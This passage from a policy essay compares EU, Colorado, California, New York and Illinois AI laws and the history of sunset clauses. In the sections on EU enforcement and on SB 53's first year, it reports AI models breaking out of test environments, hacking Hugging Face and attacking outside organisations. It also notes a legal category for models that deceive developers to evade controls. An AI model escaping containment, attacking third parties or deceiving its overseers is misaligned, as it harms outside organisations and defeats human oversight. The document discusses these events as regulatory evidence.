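Officially, the EU delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national supervisory authorities were behind schedule. Legislators had written the duties in general terms and expected the standards to specify how companies should meet them. The EU says in the Omnibus's preamble that compliance had become more burdensome than expected and that keeping the 2026 date risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs.

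The Commission had first proposed something closer to a sunrise clause. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the proposed delay depended on whether the standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were ready, and could last until December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. These are easier to plan for, but companies will have until December 2027 even if the standards arrive early, and legislators will face the same pressure to postpone if the standards are late again.

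Some of the supporting material was unfinished in late 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission was collecting comments until January 2027 on a draft template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. Certain organisations that use high-risk systems will have to carry out this assessment from December 2027.

The Omnibus's postponement also means that another sixteen months of product launches in fields such as hiring and education can remain exempt after the new dates arrive. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling new units of the same type. For example, a hiring tool for private employers launched in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first sale under the old timetable, but it can now stay outside the rules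 until its design changes significantly. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

The Omnibus also tightened the Act in places. Its two new bans respond to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, and to AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, a larger role in supervising products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and set out powers such as on-site inspections. But it softened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and they now have to take measures that support this without guaranteeing any particular level of understanding.

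The Commission's plans to change the Act drew objections from European Digital Rights, Access Now and Witness, civil society groups that had worked hard to get it passed. According to Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser in The Regulatory Review, they warned that changing the Act in response to American pressure could undermine protections they had only just won. The Trump administration had apparently pressed the EU to loosen its rules, especially for very large American AI companies.

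Yet the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred the rules for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe, and those rules are the ones aimed most directly at those companies. American influence may still have played a part, since the same companies also sell products for high-risk uses. But if American pressure were the whole explanation, one would expect the model rules to have been postponed first.

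### The first use of the powers over models

Developers of general-purpose models had legal duties from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish violations for the first year. Andreas Mätzler, who represents such developers, describes the supervision during that year as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand information, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

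McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that 38 officials would handle enforcement. That is small for the job. In a report cited by Lawfare, the organisation Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One, sent to developers, covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. Such requests do not imply that a company has broken the law.

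By then the Commission was asking about a more urgent matter, attacks that AI models had carried out during tests. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models attacked three organisations. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission confirmed in October that both companies had received requests for information. On 6 November the Commission also asked them how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

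Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the second round to reporters in Lisbon. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that the two companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) are doing. Casper and colleagues' case for process rules is mostly about companies that keep evidence to themselves, but a reporting duty is also much less useful when the company hasn't noticed the incident, unless another rule makes it monitor its agents properly.

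The Commission received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, and by early December it had not penalised OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies to start in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

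Any case would have to address whether the Act covers testing, which is when the attacks happened. Some lawyers think its duties apply only to models already on the market. According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission won't apply the rules to testing as such, but it will if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as it believes happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 helps the Commission here because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that arise during development.

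This looks like another case of Leicht's moving target. Legislators designed most of the Act around a product's release to customers, but agents have since done damage before release. Virkkunen says the Act can keep up because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A court may eventually have to decide whether she is right, and until then companies can't be sure which of their internal tests the Act covers.

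Civil society groups that had been defending the law's text are now calling for its enforcement. Uuk describes an open letter in which the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask EU leaders to enforce the frontier rules fully, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. The groups also want the EU to develop its own ways to check developers' claims about computing and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

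### Colorado's law, replaced before it began

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the United States in May 2024. Like the EU's high-risk rules, it covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, health care or a place in education. The companies that made such systems and the organisations that used them would have had a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment resulting from an AI system. The law didn't address catastrophic risk, so it is mostly evidence about the politics of broad laws rather than about frontier models.

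Governor Jared Polis signed it with stated reservations. Attempts to amend it in the 2025 session failed, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators later moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 law will therefore never take effect. The replacement starts on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026, two and a half years after passing the original law, Colorado still had no such duties in force.

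The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. It drops the duty of care against discrimination. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that it also drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, and limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. Consumers keep some rights, including the right to notice. The state must also write detailed rules, which the old law left optional.

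Colorado's 2024 law faced both political opposition and a federal court challenge. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people who feared high costs, with many in the technology industry warning that companies would avoid Colorado. ComplianceHub, a less authoritative source, names Elon Musk's company xAI as the plaintiff and reports that the US Justice Department joined the case. It also reports that a court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026 and that the replacement passed by 34 votes to 1 and 57 to 6. If those counts are right, even most of the legislators who favoured consumer protection preferred the smaller law to the risk of getting no law or waiting again.

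### Telling learning from lobbying

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser consider revision crucial to regulating a changing field. They compare AI with early steam trains. Authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. Rules for AI may contain similar mistakes, which people can correct once they know more. Writing in The Regulatory Review, they express unease about how certain both sides of the EU debate seemed, and they want regulators to gather evidence and adjust the rules continuously.

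They are right that there is more than one chance to regulate AI. But they deliberately set the politics aside, so we can't use their principle to tell whether a particular revision came from learning, since a government that gives in to a lobby can also describe the change as humility.

Ideally, a change to a provision would be based on new information about that provision. The EU's delay partly meets this standard. Anyone could check whether the technical standards existed, and if they didn't, a delay was reasonable. But this was information about the EU's own administration. There was still no evidence about whether the high-risk rules protect people, because no company had yet had to follow them. Colorado had even less evidence. It repealed a duty of care that nobody had ever worked under, largely because of predictions about its cost from the people who would have paid it. Those predictions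 may have been correct, but the repeal means they can't be tested.

A change to a law should also match the reason for it. Late standards justify a later start, and the EU mostly kept the high-risk duties and moved the dates. Late standards wouldn't justify removing the duties, and they don't obviously justify a lasting exemption for every product that companies launch in the meantime. Colorado removed the main duties altogether, which requires an argument that the duties were wrong and not just early. Legislators of both parties accepted such an argument, but it was based on cost and legal risk rather than observed results.

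Regulators can also learn from lobbying. A company that complains about a rule may be giving them true information about the rule's costs, so evidence that it lobbied doesn't show that the revision was a mistake. The EU's official reason is also open to question, because companies help write technical standards and can influence how long the work takes. Records of who delayed the standards, and why, would be better evidence than statements from either side.

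The clearest evidence would be a commitment that legislators published in advance, stating which facts would lead them to postpone a duty and which would lead them to keep it or bring it forward. The Commission's original proposal partly did this by tying the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of the standards. Parliament and the Council replaced that condition with calendar dates, which made it harder to say what would count against another delay.

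Both cases also complicate the usual claim that rules are hard to undo, or that *s* in the two-period example (the chance that a review fails to repeal an unneeded rule) is high. Colorado repealed its law within two years, and the EU took eight months to postpone the largest part of its Act. This chance is probably low before a duty applies, when no company has built its business around compliance and a deadline forces legislators to act. It may rise later, since the EU left its rules for general-purpose models unchanged, and those already applied. But the EU did weaken the duty on staff training, which had applied for even longer.

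Companies that prepare for the original deadlines lose the most when a law is postponed. An EU company that was ready in August 2026 has paid for compliance sixteen months before a competitor that waited, and it may have to redo some of the work when the standards are published. A Colorado company that wrote impact assessments for the 2024 law no longer needs them under state law, though a list of the AI tools it uses will probably still be useful.

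Postponements also give companies a reason to delay preparing. Suppose that preparing a year ahead costs €1 million and rushing in the final months costs €1.6 million. If a company waits, and the probability that legislators will scrap the duty before it starts is *p*, its expected cost is 1.6(1 − *p*) million euros. Waiting is cheaper when *p* is above 0.375, and a company that watched what happened in Colorado could reasonably estimate a higher probability than that. If many companies then wait, business really will be unprepared as the next deadline approaches, and legislators will hear about it.

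## Frontier AI laws added one at a time in California, New York and Illinois

California also began with a broad AI bill and ended up with a narrower law, but its governor vetoed the broad bill before any company had to prepare for it. The state has since added to its frontier AI rules in steps, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with their own additions.

### The bill that failed

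State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), legislators amended the bill ten times before passing it at the end of August. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If they failed, the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the board would have set audit standards and updated the definition of a covered model by regulation.

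Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Besides asking for more evidence, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. Other critics worried that as computing got cheaper, a threshold based on a fixed number of operations would eventually cover many ordinary models. Legislators had added the $100 million condition to prevent this.

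Newsom's complaint about model size was an argument for a law that covered more models, but the law he signed a year later kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped most of the duties. It met his objection about evidence but did nothing about small, dangerous models.

### "Trust but verify" and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for a policy framework, which Bommasani and colleagues published on 17 June 2025. They took no side on particular bills. Under their "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own precautions because they have much of the technical expertise. The companies disclose the evidence for these precautions, and public bodies check their claims.

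Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

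Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's civil penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation.

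The Assembly committee lists what legislators removed to reduce opposition:

| Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Fuller duties from $100 million in revenue | Fuller duties from $500 million |
| Penalties of up to $10 million | Penalties of up to $1 million |
| Attorney general can adjust who is covered | A state department advises the legislature |
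| Public risk assessments for models used inside the company | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Contractors have whistleblower protection | Only certain employees have it |

The final law also leaves out a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control after a critical incident. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes this requirement.

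The whistleblower rules in California's frontier AI law protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

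These cuts removed more of the provisions for verifying what companies do than of those that rely on trusting them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that officials have no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, so they have to depend on news reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough". A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no standard for how demanding the framework must be. Companies therefore have an incentive to make vague promises, which are legally safer than precise ones.

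SB 53 has no sunset clause. Under a small sunrise clause, the part that plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, takes effect only if legislators fund it. The group that draws up the plan dissolves once it has delivered its report.

### A threshold that ages

The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is rising quickly, and a legal summary on Mondaq cites a projection of more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be far behind the frontier by then. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models.

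SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to change them. The department must consider thresholds in federal and international rules and consult academics, companies and open-source developers. It should also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply.

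Those criteria conflict. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but outsiders can't easily check the figure. Testing what the finished model can do might measure danger better, but that can't happen until training ends.

Under the statute, the department can only recommend updates to the definitions each year. If legislators ignore the recommendations, the threshold stays at 10^26. Some summaries suggest the department has more power, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), which describes the definitions as "to be updated annually". SB 1047 would have let a board change its coverage by regulation, and an earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. The European Commission can change its own threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects.

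A better compute threshold may not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, and improved further when given more computing time per question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at those subjects, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition.

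Training compute is also hard to count. Developers often train models on text generated by other models, and a law has to specify whether the compute used to generate that text counts. Training runs crash and restart from a saved point, so someone has to decide whether to count the lost work. If a model one day keeps learning from its users, its total could rise for as long as anyone uses it. Each question has a workable answer, but states could choose different ones, and a company just under the limit would have a reason to pick the most convenient.

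Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead. In their example, a law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They compare this with finance, where American regulators often base a firm's duties on its size and other features because financial products change quickly. Drug regulation works product by product, but drugs take years to develop and don't change after they leave the factory.

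Their stronger argument, in my reading of the cases they give, concerns dangers that no single model contains.

A company might lose a poorly guarded but valuable training method to a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of which reaches the compute threshold. Rules about the company's conduct could cover all of these risks, which rules about individual models would miss.

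SB 53 is already partly a law of this kind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that it combines a threshold for models with one for developers, and its frameworks have to cover internal governance and the company's own use of its models. But the developer threshold is based on revenue, and one based on spending can cover different companies. A start-up with no sales that spent $1.5 billion on a frontier model would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one, so it wouldn't have to publish a framework. Under a spending rule it would have the full set of duties. If computing became so cheap that a company with $600 million in revenue could train a model above 10^26 operations for $50 million, SB 53 would cover that company in full, but the spending rule would leave it out.

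Whether the second result is a mistake depends on how closely the danger of a company's models tracks its spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would rarely have to adjust the rule. They are probably right, but Newsom's objection about small models applies at least as strongly to a spending threshold. California's legislators acknowledged the problem in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that more legislation may then be needed.

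### New York copies, Illinois adds audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version was stricter than California's law and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, she and the legislature had agreed to bring it close to California's law, and they completed the changes with an amendment in March 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the result as another "trust but verify" law, which requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents.

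New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and is setting up an office to oversee them. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* identifies incident reporting as the area where the act is more prescriptive. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam, gives the act's starting date as January 2027.

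Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 after the state House passed it unanimously. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

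California had planned to start audits in 2030, but legislators removed them. Illinois revived the idea, with audits starting two years earlier. According to the National Law Review, the Illinois law's requirement for annual statements about a company's identity and ownership and its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk begin on 1 January 2027. The frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections and audits begin on 1 January 2028.

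Comparisons of the three laws sometimes exaggerate their differences. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents monthly updates for whistleblowers and quarterly summaries for directors as improvements on California's SB 53, which already contains both. Illinois goes further by protecting contractors, whom California had removed from SB 53. According to the same firm, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

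MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. It also reports that OpenAI endorsed the laws as the basis of a national standard and called the process "reverse federalism". Copying makes compliance simpler for a company that sells its models everywhere, but it leaves little variation to compare, which weakens the claim that the states are acting as laboratories.

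### California returns to auditing

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The laws cover who may carry out an audit and how, but neither makes audits compulsory, as the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests. California has therefore begun to organise auditors before deciding which companies must hire one. Illinois required audits first and has until 2028 to find out whether enough qualified auditors exist.

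Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators can have a conflict of interest because they sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Illinois's ban on financial interests may not solve this, since an auditor that owns no shares in a developer can still want the developer to hire it again.

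| Law | Main addition | Copied or left out | Duties begin | Review or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Duty of reasonable care; state board | Not applicable | Never | Board could have updated coverage |
| SB 53, California (September 2025) | Published frameworks; incident reports; whistleblower protection | Kept the compute threshold; left out the duty of care, board and audits | January 2026 | Yearly advice on definitions; no expiry |
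| RAISE Act, New York (December 2025) | Faster incident reports; oversight office | Copied much of SB 53; dropped its own limits on releases | January 2027 | Legal summaries list no expiry |
| SB 315, Illinois (July 2026) | Yearly independent audits | Copied SB 53's main definitions | A few in January 2027; most in January 2028 | Legal summaries list no expiry |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (September 2026) | Standards for verifiers; register of auditors | Left open who must have an audit | January 2027 by the state's default rule; Newsom told agencies to hurry | News accounts list no expiry |

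### Transparency first, and what comes second

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the reasoning behind this sequence in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". He thinks legislators should begin by making frontier companies disclose what they know about their models. Over time, the disclosures would show how serious the risks are and which precautions work, and legislators could then write stricter rules for the dangers they had good evidence of. If the evidence was reassuring, they could leave the law as it was.

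Amodei is cautious partly because he thinks it is easy to regulate the wrong thing when a technology changes quickly. He wants governments to "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done" and to exempt smaller companies. He also has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic supported SB 53 and already published much of what the law requires. But people with quite different interests agree with him about the first step. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point on the grounds that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

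Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, welcomes Amodei's principles but complains that state legislators don't follow them. He says many state AI laws provide too little support for collecting data on whether they work and lack sunset clauses that would force legislators to find out. He cites proposals in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes hourly, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders help, and users may learn to ignore them along with more important warnings.

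SB 53 exists mainly to collect information, so the complaint about data applies less to it, but the complaint about sunsets applies fully. Its yearly review covers which companies and models the law applies to, and nobody has to review whether the frameworks or incident reports are doing any good. Both "tightening as evidence arrives" and loosening the law therefore depend on legislators deciding to reopen it. An expiry date at the end of 2028 would have forced a decision after two rounds of official reports, but a deadlocked legislature could have let the reporting duty lapse and lost its main source of evidence.

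The transparency-first argument has a more basic limit. In the two-period example, a reporting duty was better than waiting without information, but it did not reduce harm in the first period. Amodei's sequence works best if the early incidents are small enough to learn from.

### What the first year produced

According to CalMatters (2025), Bommasani's group at Stanford University studied 13 AI companies before SB 53 took effect and found that only three regularly reported incidents. The group also found that the companies' average transparency score had fallen over the previous year.

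By late 2026 the three state laws had somewhat changed what companies published. In May, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states. The legislation had this effect even though two of the three laws had not yet taken effect. The framework doesn't show that OpenAI took any precaution it would otherwise have skipped.

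There is much less public evidence about incidents, partly because SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblower reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until 1 January 2027, and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due from the same date. Outsiders therefore had no official count of incidents throughout SB 53's first year.

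*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is mostly a guide to implementing California's SB 53. It treats some basic matters as choices the state is still making, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but say the state still needs to build more capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

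The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows why the second gap matters. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which seems to mean mass casualties or damage of around a billion dollars. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. A developer could plausibly argue that a break-in at another company, with no injuries, fits none of the four.

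One could also argue the opposite. The reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. But legislators had deliberately narrowed some of these categories in 2025 to cases where harm had already happened. That was a poor choice for a law meant to produce evidence, because it excludes many near misses.

Enforcement is equally hard to assess. The attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but without audits or inspections, someone else usually has to notice the violation first. Few cases could mean that companies are complying or that nobody is checking.

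### Did the later laws use the evidence?

Given the dates, lawmakers couldn't have learned much from SB 53's results. Hochul signed RAISE before SB 53 took effect. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, less than five months after California's duties began and before the attacks of that summer. California legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in early 2025, before SB 53 became law, although the governor signed them after the attacks. None of these legislators could have read an official summary of SB 53's incident reports, because the first one wasn't due until 2027.

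R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* treats such copying as a general fault of state AI policy. Its best example is a different California law that requires large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Newsom asked legislators to fix that law before it took effect, but by then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

The criticism is less damaging for SB 315 than for the labelling laws. Critics had already seen from the text of SB 53 in 2025 that it gave officials no systematic way to check compliance, so Illinois's legislators didn't need a year of data to find that gap, and audits were a reasonable response. Nobody yet knows whether an audit can detect a dangerous model. Illinois will require audits from 2028 regardless of what anyone learns before then, although its legislators have time to read California's first reports and amend the law.

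The order of the steps also suggests that politics mattered more than new information, and that legislators were largely reviving old ideas as they became easier to pass. An earlier version of SB 53 included audits, but legislators removed them to reduce opposition, and Illinois adopted them the following year. Proposals on shutting down models have a similar history.

The clearest response to evidence came on 18 November 2026, when Newsom released recommendations from experts he had convened in September. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The experts want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing of companies' models during training, development and deployment.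 They also recommend wider incident reporting and state powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

These proposals go well beyond transparency, and in some respects beyond SB 1047. They respond to events that had not yet happened when Newsom vetoed that bill for lack of evidence. But the public learned of the most prominent incidents from the companies involved, not from reports under SB 53. If legislators take up the recommendations in 2027, they will be the first in this sequence able to consult the official figures before voting.

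## What happened when sunset clauses came due

California's legislators can leave SB 53 in force indefinitely without deciding whether it works. Some legal scholars think AI statutes should expire unless legislators make that decision. American lawmakers have put expiry dates in laws since before independence, so there is a long record of what they do when those dates arrive.

### The argument for expiry dates

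In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) describe a sunset clause as shifting the burden of proof to a rule's supporters, who have to win a vote to keep it. They want supporters to win that vote with evidence. If a law required AI developers to hire auditors, for example, legislators would have to find out whether the audits had reduced any risk before renewing it.

Dickinson and Frazier would add a sunrise clause, which The Fulcrum describes as a checklist for confirming that the agency has staff and money and has consulted the companies concerned. Frazier suggests in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that one might have helped California's privacy agency, which fell so far behind in writing its rules that a court postponed them. Dickinson and Frazier also want a retrospective review, with the statute specifying in advance who does it, what they measure, and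 which findings should lead to revision or repeal.

Dickinson and Frazier don't expect legislators to do much of this, because it means paying for evaluators and explaining changes that look like backtracking, while voters reward visible action. They would rather rely on the common law, the rules judges develop case by case. If a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime, a court can ask whether the company was at fault for publishing the accusation. If an autonomous machine injures someone, the court can ask whether the design was defective or an operator was careless. Standards such as reasonable care don't become obsolete when the technology changes, and lawsuits reveal facts that nobody had when the technology was new. Dickinson and Frazier also think courts are better insulated from politics, since private plaintiffs sue to recover their losses, not to please officials.

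Liability is much weaker protection against a catastrophe. Dickinson and Frazier partly allow for this by accepting narrow, temporary statutes on top of the common law where new, systemic risks appear. Much of their position on frontier AI therefore depends on how well expiry dates work.

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) is more hopeful about legislatures. By the 1770s most American colonial assemblies had standing committees to report on temporary laws that needed renewing, and the US Constitution still limits army appropriations to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit because it would make Congress debate the army regularly and in public. Gersen thinks temporary laws especially suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers know least when they first respond and can use what they have since learned when they vote on renewal. But he sees a weakness in Hamilton's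 reasoning, because a temporary law may be easier to pass than a permanent one and legislators may examine it less carefully the second time.

Ranchordás (2015) applies similar reasoning to innovation. When regulators can't predict what a new product will do, she recommends temporary rules that they test and review systematically, or sunrise clauses that announce safety requirements early enough for companies to adjust. The usual objection is that temporary laws undermine legal certainty, people's ability to know which rules they will live under. Ranchordás replies that certainty doesn't require laws to stay the same forever, and that accepting some uncertainty now makes the law more dependable in the long run by keeping it in line with society. This is persuasive if the law changes because someone learned something, but an accidental lapse creates uncertainty without keeping the law up to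 date.

Other scholars doubt that this learning happens. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal votes and concludes that they depend on the permanent law that would apply if the temporary policy expired, and on whether certain key legislators find that law acceptable, rather than on the temporary policy itself.

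In the earlier two-period example, a reviewed rule cost 12 + 8*s*, where *s* was the chance that legislators fail to repeal a rule that proves unnecessary. Suppose a sunset clause reduces *s* to zero but creates a chance *q* that legislators fail to renew the rule when the danger is real. Each such failure replaces a cost of 10 with a loss of 40, and the danger is real with probability 0.2, so the expected cost is 12 + 6*q*. The sunset clause is better if *q* is less than four-thirds of *s*. If the later loss were 100 instead of 40, the expected cost would be 12 + 18*q*, and *q* would have to be less than about 0.44*s*. Sunset clauses therefore require legislators to renew useful rules more reliably when the possible harm is larger.

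### State agencies with closing dates

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. The law set closing dates for regulatory agencies, many of them boards that license occupations, and required a review before each date to help legislators decide whether the public still needed the agency. By the early 1980s about 36 states had similar laws. The political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed them in 1990 and found that about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs.

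The reviews produced evidence, but they took a lot of staff time and money. Legislators renewed most of the agencies, which disappointed people who had expected many to close. Members of the licensed professions had strong reasons to attend the hearings and lobby for their boards, while customers who might have benefited from abolition had little reason to attend. Several states decided that the reviews weren't worth the time and money, especially for small boards whose closure would save almost nothing.

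The number of closures understates the effect of the reviews, however, because legislators often changed an agency's powers or procedures when they renewed it. That is arguably a better use of evidence than abolition. Colorado and Texas still have sunset reviews. In Colorado, officials in the Department of Regulatory Agencies apply statutory criteria, such as whether the regulation is necessary to protect the public. In Texas, a commission of legislators and members of the public conducts the reviews with its own staff.

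Even an established sunset system can close an agency by accident. Few Texas legislators set out to end the licensing of plumbers in 2019, but the House voted down a bill to move it to another agency, and the session ended without any other bill to continue the plumbing board. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board open with an executive order, citing the recovery from Hurricane Harvey, which had struck two years earlier.

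### Two security laws that lapsed

Federal sunset clauses usually apply to a single programme. Two of the laws below granted powers or legal protections for security work, and the other two temporarily banned regulation or taxes.

| Temporary law | First deadline | What Congress did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules for chemical plants (2006) | October 2009 | Renewed them repeatedly, then let them lapse on 28 July 2023 |
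| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | 30 September 2025 | Let it lapse twice, and extended it three times, most recently to 11 December 2026 |
| Ban on new taxes on internet access (1998) | October 2001 | Let it lapse twice, renewed it repeatedly, and made it permanent in February 2016 |
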